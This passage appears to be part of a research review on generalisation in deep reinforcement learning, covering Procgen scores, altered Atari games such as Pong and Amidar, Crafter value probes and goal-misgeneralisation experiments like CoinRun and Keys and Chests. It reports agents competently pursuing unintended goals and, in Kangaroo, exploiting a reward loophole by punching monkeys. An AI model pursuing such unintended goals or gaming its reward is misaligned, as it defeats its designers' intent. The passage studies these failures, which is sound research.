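| StarPilot | 44.68 | 42.56 | 48.61 | 46.38 |
| Dodgeball | 6.90 | 2.19 | 13.24 | 10.95 |
| Heist | 7.41 | 1.98 | 8.36 | 4.12 |
| Maze | 9.26 | 4.69 | 9.77 | 5.41 |

The gap is small in CoinRun and StarPilot. The new network halves it in Dodgeball but hardly changes it in Maze. Horsch and colleagues expected this difference, because an agent in Dodgeball can mostly attend to its immediate surroundings, while solving a maze requires nearly the whole picture. Solving a level of Maze or Heist earns 10 points, so the new network's average scores imply that it solved about 54 per cent of the new mazes and 41 per cent of the new Heist levels. ExpGen's 2023 results are well above both.

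*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) also describes Maze and Heist as the hardest Procgen games to generalise in, and says that for years methods barely improved on a random walk. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured random play in eight Procgen games. In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones, while PPO agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.94 and 3.00. The PPO agents had learned something about the training levels, but on new levels their score was indistinguishable from chance. If random play does about as well under Horsch and colleagues' conditions, their 4.12 is only a little above chance, and the standard network's 1.98 is below it.

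After a shorter run of 8 million steps, Keshari's CoinRun agents had a gap of only 0.02 between training and held-out levels. The gap was small because the agents were mediocre on both, earning just 5.72 out of 10 on held-out levels, compared with 3.28 for random play.

The score also depends on how the agent turns its network's output into an action. PPO produces a probability for each action, and a tester can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most probable action. In Miner, a digging game, the same networks earned 5.93 on held-out levels when sampling and 0.60 when always taking the most probable action, while random play earned 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action may repeat a failing move forever, though the experiments do not establish this. This explanation would fit Ghosh and colleagues' argument, because an unsure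 agent without memory does better if it varies its guesses.

Low held-out scores can have different causes in different games. In *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*, Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate difficulty in seeing from difficulty in learning what to do. They replaced the artwork with clear labels for each kind of object and measured how much scores on held-out levels improved. They then kept the labels, withheld some of the rewards during training, and measured how much scores fell. CoinRun was mainly hard to see, and Maze was hard in both ways. Heist seemed relatively easy in both, which is odd given its scores, but this may only mean that neither change moved a score that was already low.

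### Cues that hold in every level

If an agent does well on held-out levels, and as well as it does on its training levels, it has not simply memorised the training levels. It may still rely on a shortcut, because the held-out levels come from the same generator, and a cue that is reliable in every generated level is just as reliable in the test.

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that goes to the coin and an agent that runs to the right-hand end do equally well on every level the generator can build. Training on more levels doesn't help us tell them apart. Agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels solved 98 per cent of new ones, which is consistent with either behaviour. When researchers later moved the coin, the agent they tested ignored it.

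In Song and colleagues' terms, held-out levels can expose an agent's reliance on g, the part of the observation that changes from level to level, but not its reliance on the wrong features within f, which includes every coincidence the generator never breaks. They can also miss a coincidence that usually holds. If the lamp in the corridor is right 95 per cent of the time, an agent that follows it scores about 95 per cent on both training and held-out levels.

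*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a related criticism of benchmarks that vary only the generator's random seed. The researcher can choose how many levels to train on, but can't vary one feature and hold the rest fixed without modifying the generator. The survey recommends environments that generate some details at random and let the researcher control the important features. For example, we could train an agent on some levels with reduced friction and others with reduced gravity, but none with both, and then test it on levels with both.

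## Changing one thing in a game the agent has mastered

Some coincidences hold in every level a generator can build, but a researcher can break them by hand. The researcher freezes a trained agent and changes one element of the game it has mastered, such as an opponent's movements or an object's colour. If the agent's score then collapses, its policy must have depended in some way on that element staying the same.

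### Amidar

Witty, Lee and colleagues developed this method in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves around a grid of 88 line segments and earns reward the first time it covers each one, while five enemies patrol. The player always starts in the same place, and the enemies follow a fixed schedule. Witty and colleagues rebuilt the game so that they could edit all of these features directly, and trained DQN agents on the unedited version.

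The situations an agent could face fall into three groups. On-policy states are the ones it reaches by following its own policy. Off-policy states are ones that some other way of playing would reach from the normal start. Unreachable states are legal positions that no way of playing can produce. For example, if the player can fill in a segment only by walking along it, a game that begins with a segment on the far side of the board already filled is in an unreachable state.

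The unreachable states matter most for this purpose. An agent explores during training, so it may already have visited any given off-policy state. A huge table that stored the best action for every reachable state would pass every test on those states, and few people would say it generalises. Witty and colleagues cite 2017 work by Kansky and colleagues, whose agents coped with changes of this kind when they had a suitable representation to learn from, but nobody had shown the same for a deep network learning from pixels.

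Besides the reward an agent collected, Witty and colleagues measured its value estimate error,

error(s) = v̂(s) − v(s)

where v̂(s) is the return the network predicts from state s and v(s) is the return the agent goes on to earn on average. If the network predicts 30 and the agent earns 4, the error is 26.

They produced unreachable states by making one of five changes before play began. They also trained a new agent on each altered game, to check that a network of this type could learn to play it. The table gives the reward these new agents earned, as a percentage of what the original agent earned in the original game:

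| Change | Reward of an agent trained on the altered game |
|---|---|
| Add one line segment in a random place | 94% |
| Start the player in a random place | 90% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Move one enemy up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The original agent did worst when it started in a random place or when some segments were already filled. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered a single segment. In one case, filling in one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though this left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. New agents trained in these two conditions earned 90 and 77 per cent, so the altered games were not too hard for the network. This control is much less helpful when enemies are removed, because an agent trained with fewer enemies earned only 14 per cent, which is odd for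 a safer board. If the original agent scored low there, we could infer little about what it had learned.

In normal play, the errors in the agent's value estimates were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated the value, and the errors were largest where the agent earned the least reward. The network kept predicting a good return while the agent stood still, so the failure could not be detected from the value estimate.

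Witty and colleagues then tried to train agents that would cope better. Making the network smaller helped in some conditions, and stopping training early helped a little. Starting each training game with 50 random moves helped most. It nearly doubled the agent's reward in all five altered games, and also in games the agent took over partway through from a human player. With one enemy moved, the agent's reward came close to that of an agent trained on that alteration. The agent still never encountered the altered games in training, but the random moves exposed it to many combinations of player position, enemy positions and filled segments that would otherwise never occur together, so it had less chance to rely on a fixed routine.

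To test whether the improved agents had learned better visual features, Witty and colleagues froze the convolutional layers, which process the image, and retrained the remaining layers for 25 million steps on a version in which the enemies moved by a different rule. Agents that had coped better with the altered games were not consistently better at learning the new version, so a more robust policy doesn't have to come from more reusable features in the early layers.

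### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The Amidar changes showed that the agents were brittle, but not what they relied on. In Pong, researchers first found a cue the agent relied on, then designed a change to test it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions people can read. Instead of an image, such an agent receives a list of objects with their positions and the distances between them. PPO trains a small network on this list, and a second procedure converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

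The tree for Pong bases its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and makes little use of the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the correlation between the heights of the ball and that paddle is above 0.99. The ball also flickers on an Atari screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

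An invented example shows why the habit is harmless in the original game and how a small change exposes it. Suppose heights run from 0 to 160 units and a paddle reaches the ball if the paddle's centre is within 8 units of the ball's height.

1. The opponent hits the ball at height 60, and the ball travels towards the agent, climbing to 120.
2. In the original game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay and reaches 117.
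3. An agent that follows the ball moves to 120, and an agent that follows the paddle moves to 117. Both return the ball.
4. Now we freeze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, so the paddle stays at 60.
5. The agent that follows the ball still moves to 120 and returns it. The agent that follows the paddle moves to 60 and misses by a wide margin.

The ball's height corresponds to the food in the corridor example, and the height of the opponent's paddle corresponds to the lamp. Freezing the paddle is a cue-conflict test, in which two cues that coincided in training now point to different actions. It should make the game slightly easier for a player who watches the ball, because the opponent can't get into position early.

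Delfosse and colleagues ran this test and another in which the opponent played normally but was invisible. With the opponent hidden, the scores of both their readable agents and ordinary deep networks dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the networks had seemed to attend to the right things.

They then removed the opponent from the readable agents' list of objects and trained them again. These agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the hidden opponent, often by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach. This shows that the hidden version can be won, and that an agent can learn to use the ball when it can't use the opponent as a cue.

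We can see the shortcut directly in the readable agents, because the opponent's paddle appears in their rule, but in the deep networks we have to infer it from the fall in score. Networks trained on Pong also seem to depend on the paddle to different degrees. In later tests, an agent trained with the IMPALA algorithm, which used a more complex network, scored 9 in the original game and 6 in an altered version, on a scale from −21 to 21.

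### Why an easier game is a better test

Researchers had already shown that DQN agents do badly on harder versions of their training games. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because an agent that understands the original game well might also fail, as a person might. In their 2025 paper challenging DQN's reputation for generalising, Delfosse and colleagues therefore concentrate on simplifications, which they define as changes that leave human scores the same or higher. An agent that has learned the skills the original game requires should need no others to play an easier version, so if its score falls, the difficulty of the game can't be the explanation.

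They built a tool called HackAtari for making such changes. The code of Atari games is proprietary, so HackAtari edits the console's memory while the game runs. To freeze the opponent in Pong, Delfosse and colleagues found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever its value shows that the ball is moving towards the agent, the tool overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value. HackAtari has more than 224 variations covering more than 33 games. These are some of the simpler ones:

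- In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still.
- In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, the blocks are lined up and don't move.
- In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey, the monkeys and falling coconuts that can kill her are gone.
- In Space Invaders, the player's shields are 1 or 3 pixels further to the right, which people often don't notice.

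Delfosse and colleagues tested DQN and two of its descendants (C51 and i-DQN), PPO, IMPALA and several agents that receive information about objects. They trained PPO and some of the object-based agents themselves and took the rest from public repositories. Each agent had 200 million frames of training on the original games. They then ran each one for 30 episodes per game, without further training. The tests covered 17 games and 30 variations according to the paper's text, though its table of scores lists 32 variations.

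### How to measure the fall

Scores in different Atari games are not comparable, so Delfosse and colleagues convert them with the formula

normalised score = (agent − random) / (expert − random)

where "random" is the score of random play and "expert" that of a skilled human. Random play has a normalised score of 0, and expert play has a score of 1. They measure the effect of a variation separately, as

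change = [(S_altered − R_altered) − (S_original − R_original)] / |S_original − R_original|

where S is the agent's score and R is the score of random play in the same version of the game. Subtracting R matters because an easier game may also be easier for an agent that presses buttons at random.

The two measures can give very different impressions. Suppose an expert scores 1,000, random play scores 0, and an agent scores 5,000 in the original game and 2,000 in the altered one. The agent has lost 60 per cent of its performance, but its normalised score is still 2, twice the expert's. If random play scores 500 in the altered game, the agent's margin over random play falls from 5,000 to 1,500, a loss of 70 per cent.

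Delfosse and colleagues summarise results across many games with the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For the normalised scores 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2, 3 and 40, the ordinary mean is 5.85, almost entirely because of the 40, while the interquartile mean is 0.9. The drawback is that the interquartile mean discards a few total failures along with the exceptional successes.

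### Results for agents and people

Every type of agent did worse on the altered games. IMPALA still performed above expert level on average, but its performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that Delfosse and colleagues also had people play. The agents with readable decision trees lost the least performance, about 20 per cent overall.

For the human study, the researchers recruited people online who were not professional gamers. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. The paper's numbers for this study are also inconsistent. It reports that 160 people finished and that the researchers selected 134, but the analysis covers 128, or between eight and nine per game. People's scores generally held up in the altered games, except in Ms Pac-Man.

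The advantage of agents that receive information about objects depends on what changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tested several such agents on Amidar after replacing the picture of the enemies with a pig or the picture of the player with a roller. Three of them had these average scores:

| What the agent receives | Original | Enemies look like pigs | Player looks like a roller |
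|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | 565 | 555 | 150 |
| Each object as a plain box | 520 | 531 | 541 |
| A separate layer for each kind of object | 526 | 108 | 527 |

The agent with the ordinary screen depended on the player's appearance but hardly at all on the enemies'. The plain boxes solved this problem by hiding what objects look like. Separate layers protected the agent against only one of the two changes. None of these inputs reliably protected agents against changes to a game's rules. An agent can know where the objects are and still use the wrong one, as the readable Pong agents had shown.

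Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) have since rewritten more than 45 Atari games from scratch in *JAXtari*, which lets them make changes that memory editing can't. In Kangaroo, for example, they can move the ladders, whose positions are not stored in the console's memory. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on altered versions. Scores rarely improved and fell under most of the changes, including simplifications and swapped pictures that didn't affect gameplay. This is a useful replication in new software, although it involved several of the same researchers.

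### Objections and controls

A network might fail on an altered screen because the screen is unfamiliar, without relying on any particular cue. Witty and colleagues found some support for this in Amidar. In the tests where the agent did worst, the activity of the network's last layer differed most from its activity during training. The network processed a board with one extra filled segment quite differently from the original, although the two look almost the same to a person.

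Freezing the opponent's paddle in Pong answers this objection better than hiding it, because no familiar object disappears and only the relation between the ball and the paddle is new. Another control is to compare two changes that affect a similar number of pixels. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) designed such a test for Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against rows of bricks. One change recolours the bricks, and the other recolours the score display and the wall above the bricks. If unfamiliar pixels were the whole problem, both changes should harm the agent's performance about equally. The pictures in Amidar provide a rougher comparison of the same kind, since the agent with the ordinary screen ignored the pigs.

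Even the frozen paddle produces combinations of ball and paddle heights that the network has never seen. A total score can't distinguish an agent confused by these combinations from one that follows the opponent's paddle, so we would have to look at where the agent moves. An agent that follows the paddle should move to the paddle's height, while a confused agent has no reason to prefer that height. The shortcut rate in the robot experiments likewise counts only the errors that the cue predicts. But an agent that fails just because the screen is unfamiliar also lacks a general representation, so the possibility of confusion affects the diagnosis of a shortcut more than the conclusion that the agent doesn't generalise.

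A second worry is that a game can be easy for people but hard for a network. The human study can't address this, but training a fresh agent on the altered game can. Witty and colleagues did this, and the control worked for four of the five Amidar changes. In Pong, the agents retrained without the opponent in their inputs serve the same purpose.

People and networks are also hard to compare fairly. People know before they start that balls travel in straight lines and that a parked car is harmless. They also keep learning during the 15 minutes of the test, whereas the networks' weights are fixed. Everyone played the altered version last, when they had the most practice. The agents, however, had far more practice at the original game, with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

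Delfosse and colleagues dealt with part of this by choosing ordinary players and testing each on both versions. This controls for a player's skill, but not for prior knowledge or learning during the test. Comparing only people's first attempts at the altered game would reduce the problem of learning during the test, as would letting the agents train on that game for a while. The study supports the claim that the changes don't make the games harder for people better than it supports the claim that people and networks reason differently. The argument from simplification depends only on the first claim.

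That argument doesn't apply to Ms Pac-Man, where human scores fell. The variation that Delfosse and colleagues describe for this game has a new maze, which makes it a different task of similar difficulty. It isn't a simplification by their own definition, so the agents' losses could come from the difficulty of the new maze.

Delfosse and colleagues noted in 2024 that in Kangaroo, punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing to the joey, and that agents tend to learn to do this. Removing the monkeys takes away such an agent's source of points, so its score falls. But the agent hadn't misread a cue in training, because the reward did favour punching monkeys. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the objective or the best policy, and they recommend reporting changes to appearance, movement, reward and difficulty separately.

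The researchers chose the 15 variations for the human study from those on which most agents did worse, so IMPALA's large losses in 10 of the 15 overstate how often an arbitrary change would hurt it. The average over all the tested variations is a better guide, though people designed those too, often to test for a suspected weakness.

### Value estimates in Crafter

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used the same method in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* and came to a more favourable conclusion. They trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent explores a new map in every episode and earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or eating a plant. It also gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. It receives a symbolic description of its surroundings instead of an image.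 After 10 billion steps of training, the researchers froze the network, edited single elements of a scene, and recorded how the value estimate changed.

The main test concerns diamonds, which the agent can mine only if it has an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took scenes from just before the agent mined its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. If the network merely associated diamonds with reward, a diamond should raise the estimate even when the agent has no pickaxe to mine it with. If the network has learned the rule, the version with both should have the highest value. They tested other rules in similar ways:

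| Rule | Expected result | Scenes | Scenes that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining diamond takes an iron pickaxe | Highest value with both present | 3,483 | 96% |
| Mining iron takes a stone pickaxe | Highest value with both present | 6,567 | 88% |
| Only ripe plants count as food | Ripe plant worth more than unripe | 1,883 | 99% |
| Water restores a thirsty agent | Nearby water adds most when thirst is severe and health is low | 9,473 | 82% |
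| Cows feed a hungry agent | A nearby cow adds most when hunger is severe and health is low | 9,692 | 83% |

These results are strong, since a network that ranked the versions at random would match in 25 per cent of the diamond and iron scenes and 50 per cent of the plant scenes. But the diamond and iron tests are weaker than they look, because a network that simply added separate bonuses for a diamond and a pickaxe would also give the highest value to the version with both. A better test would check whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't. The water and food tests make this kind of comparison.

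Naderi and colleagues found that extra items in the agent's inventory usually lower the value estimate, which is some evidence against the two-bonus explanation. They swapped the inventories of early and late scenes from the same episode. In 89 per cent of the 10,000 pairs, both scenes got a lower estimate with the late inventory than with the early one. The agent has no memory, so its inventory is a rough record of the rewards it has already collected and can't collect again. This cue can outweigh an item's usefulness. Mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, but the network typically gives a scene with stone a lower value if the agent has the pickaxe.

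These estimates come from a single training run, and most of the scenes are from moments before a success. They also don't establish what the policy uses, because PPO uses the value estimate to train the policy but not to choose actions. The agent collected a diamond in only 35 per cent of episodes. In 69 per cent, it walked into lava, which ends the episode without the loss of reward that comes with starving. The value estimate was negative just before 72 per cent of these deaths, which is at least consistent with the behaviour. When Naderi and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and became much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants.

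The Crafter results don't contradict those from Atari, partly because the tests measure different abilities. In Crafter, the network only has to rank a few versions of a scene correctly, so it would pass even if all its estimates were far too high, as they were in the altered Amidar games. In the Atari tests, the agent has to act well for a whole episode, and one bad move can ruin the rest of it. The Crafter agent also receives symbolic input, so it doesn't have to recognise objects from pixels.

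The training experience probably matters more. A Crafter agent exploring new maps will sometimes see a diamond before it has an iron pickaxe, and will often have the pickaxe with no diamond in sight. The reward differs between these situations, so training can teach the network to distinguish them. In Pong, the opponent's paddle almost always moves with the ball, so an agent that follows either one earns nearly the same reward. A closer comparison would separate two things in Crafter that had always gone together in training.

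## Training with two cues that always coincide, then separating them

In Pong, researchers discovered after training that the opponent's paddle moves with the ball. They can also create such a coincidence on purpose. They pick two cues, such as an object and a place, make them coincide in every training level, and train an agent until it does well. They then separate the cues in a cue-conflict test and see which one the agent follows.

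As with the frozen paddle, a fall in score shows only that the policy depended on something that has changed. Researchers can tell which cue the agent followed from the direction it moves. When they plan the coincidence themselves, they also know exactly how often the cues appeared together in training, and can change that frequency without changing the rest of the game.

### The coin, the cheese and the keys

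Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of modified Procgen games. In CoinRun, they then moved the coin from the right-hand end of each level to random positions. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end.

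Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. The game's creators had found that well-trained agents collect the coin in about 98 per cent of new levels when it is in its usual place. With the coin in a random place, Armstrong and colleagues' agent collected it in 59.1 per cent. An agent running to the right will often bump into the coin, and a crude policy that picked at random from three rightward moves got it in 55.5 per cent of levels. The trained agent's extra 3.6 points could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from seeking the coin.

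Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) used a more direct control in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained their own CoinRun agents, moved the coin, and then made it invisible. The agents earned almost the same average reward whether or not they could see the coin, so they were reaching it by accident.

"The end of the level" still covers at least two cues, because the end has a wall and also lies to the right. Koch and colleagues separated these by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, but its value estimate was highest just before the wall. In a comparison of 950 images, the estimate was much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The policy and the value estimate therefore depended on different cues, neither of them the coin, although they shared most of a network.

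In a second game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Koch and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent went to the corner anyway.

In the third game, Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The game does not always put an object in the same place. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In a training level with 5 keys and 10 chests, every key can earn one reward, so an agent does well by collecting every key it sees and opening chests along the way. In a test level with 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are unneeded, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys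 in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Koch and colleagues originally called these cases failures of objective robustness, and later adopted Shah and colleagues' term, goal misgeneralisation. It means that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. An agent has a goal here if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour, whether or not its network represents the goal.

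The requirement of competence excludes agents that simply break down. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead of the agent. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of skill. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It scored far worse than random play, even though it could observe its own past rewards.

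Koch and colleagues also proposed calculating, from an agent's path, the probability that it was heading for some goal rather than following a fixed rule for reacting to what was directly in front of it. They tried this on artificial paths through a grid. The probability of goal-seeking was above 99.9 per cent for a path that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 7 per cent for one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route.

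These paths came from hand-written rules, not trained agents, and Koch and colleagues say the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. The definition also requires the agent to earn a low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that it never specifies how low. Shah and colleagues' definition adds that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which they test by asking whether a little extra training would be enough for it to do so.

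### How much separation is enough

Koch and colleagues trained further CoinRun agents with the coin in a random position in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the training levels. The more often they moved the coin, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. Moving it in 2 per cent of levels cut this failure to about a third of its original frequency. With so few altered levels, the agents had very little incentive to change, because a policy that always runs right still gets the coin in more than half of them and so would miss a reward in fewer than 1 training level in 100.

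Shah and colleagues moved the coin in more levels but over a shorter distance, placing it at random 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the way along each training level. In the test, these agents collected the coin wherever it was in the level. Randomly selected recordings in *coinrun videos* show both kinds of agent dodging monsters and obstacles, but the agent trained with the coin always at the end leaves the coin behind and runs out of time.

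The training levels did not guarantee a result this good. An agent could have earned just as much in training by running right for the first four fifths of a level and only then looking for the coin. The rewards ruled out running to the end, but not this strategy. The agents avoided it because something in the network or the training algorithm made going to the coin easier to learn. Such tendencies are called inductive biases, and in the original game they had favoured running to the end.

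Sometimes the two goals do call for different actions during training, but too rarely or too briefly for the agent to learn which one is rewarded. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent gains 1 point for eating an apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but a shielded agent destroys any monster that runs into it. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ate fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes switched to apples. The first agent had never earned points for picking up a shield and had eaten some apples, so its training did contain information that distinguished the two goals.

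If the lamp in the corridor is only occasionally wrong, correcting an agent that follows it does little to raise the average reward, which ordinary training maximises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests minimax-regret training, which instead tries to minimise the agent's worst shortfall on any level. An agent that follows the lamp loses the whole reward on levels where the lamp is wrong, and that shortfall counts in full however rare those levels are. In the paper's experiments, agents trained with minimax regret were less prone to goal misgeneralisation than ordinary ones, but did not always avoid it.

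### Colour versus shape

In the coin and cheese experiments, the two cues were a visible object and a place or direction. Koch and colleagues also separated two visual cues, colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests, apparently because it had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape.

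Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent. In the levels they checked, this completely erased the red line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When the agent went to the gem, the line was often missing from the image it received.

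They built a simpler version with a 5 × 5 maze, no dead ends and objects that stayed visible. This cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes. Most of their experiments used 100 agents that differed only in the seed, each tested on the same 1,000 levels. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random play, so they could tell from the step count whether it had kept its skill. They found that an agent heading for one object stepped on another by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80 per cent of tests as a full preference for it.

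Most of the 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose the line, while others kept choosing the gem. The explanation seems to lie in how the image is stored. The network receives separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent trained on a yellow line can learn to detect it in either channel, with these consequences:

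| Choice in the test | Agent that relies on the red channel | Agent that relies on the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees both | Sees only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both |

Agents may therefore seem to prefer yellow only because the other object is invisible in the colour channel they rely on. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as this explanation implies. Preference for the green line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in preference for the yellow gem.

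The channels don't explain every preference. Agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel against black, divided about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not say why. Some seeds also produced outliers. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Someone who tested only that agent would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the training method.

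### Preferences after one or two stages of training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how an agent's preferences depend on its whole training history. Their 12 training objects combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They trained PPO agents to reach one of these objects in 8 × 8 mazes, then trained copies of each agent to reach a second object. They began with 108 agents and added others trained with an unrewarded distractor object in the maze, for a total of 298.

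For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and they recorded which object, if either, it reached first.

They then checked whether each agent's choices were coherent. The test gives every object a score and assumes that

P(A is chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

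This implies that the odds multiply. If an agent chooses A over B three times out of four and B over C two times out of three, the odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. It should choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. When near-ties were excluded, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of the held-out pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

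The agents' coherent choices are a substantial finding, because agents that had never had to choose between objects in training could have behaved erratically. But a network that simply reacted more strongly to some colours and shapes than to others would also make coherent choices, so the finding doesn't show that the agents weigh up their options.

Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of other colours to other red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds, so the effect depended on the shape. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Koch and colleagues found the opposite, and object size may be part of the reason. In the larger mazes of the original game, an object was at most four pixels by the time the agent saw it, so it had hardly any shape to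 detect. Brown and Young drew each object in a 16 × 16 pixel square.

Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. Agents trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to pursue the cross, but kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and left the preference for the second goal's new feature weak. For example, agents trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than agents trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later added to the light.

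Two agents can therefore complete the same final stage of training and still pursue different things in a new maze. A cue-conflict test reveals the difference, but someone who looks only at the final task and score will miss it.

### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. They call the method latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers, and simulates how training would change them. Each object is a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for the features it has and a 0 for the others. The value of an object is

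v = φ · Sw

where S is a fixed table that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the others. In effect, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the object is alone in the maze, the model's probability that the agent reaches it is p = 1 / (1 + e^−v).

During each stage of training, the model adjusts w to increase the objective

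J = p + τ · h(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term favours reaching the goal. The second is largest when p is one half, so it stops p from rising all the way to 1, and the constant τ sets its strength. When there is no distractor, each update adds

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

to w. The updates stop when v reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, so a goal ends up with a value of 1.43, which corresponds to reaching it 81 per cent of the time.

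Using their fitted numbers, we can work through the first update for an agent trained on a red cross:

1. Every entry of w starts at −0.372. This gives red a value of −1.11 and the cross shape a value of −0.27, so a red cross is worth −1.38 and p is 0.20.
2. The multiplier (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) is about 0.315.
3. Adding 0.315 · Sᵀφ to w raises the value of the red cross by 0.315 × 12.57 = 3.96, where 12.57 is the squared length of Sᵀφ. Its value is now 2.58.
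4. This is above 1.43, so 1 − τv is negative, and the next updates bring the value back down until it settles at 1.43.

The same calculation gives the values of the other features, and what happens if the agent first trains on a red ring:

| Feature | Before training | After red cross only | After red ring, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | −0.27 | 1.63 | 0.44 |
| Red | −1.11 | −0.19 | 0.99 |
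| Ring | −0.92 | −1.15 | 0.90 |
| Blue | −0.92 | −1.05 | −1.05 |

After the agent trains on the red cross alone, shape accounts for most of the gain. The model predicts that, given a choice between a blue cross and a red ring, this agent will reach the blue cross in 58 per cent of episodes, the red ring in 9 per cent and neither in 33 per cent.

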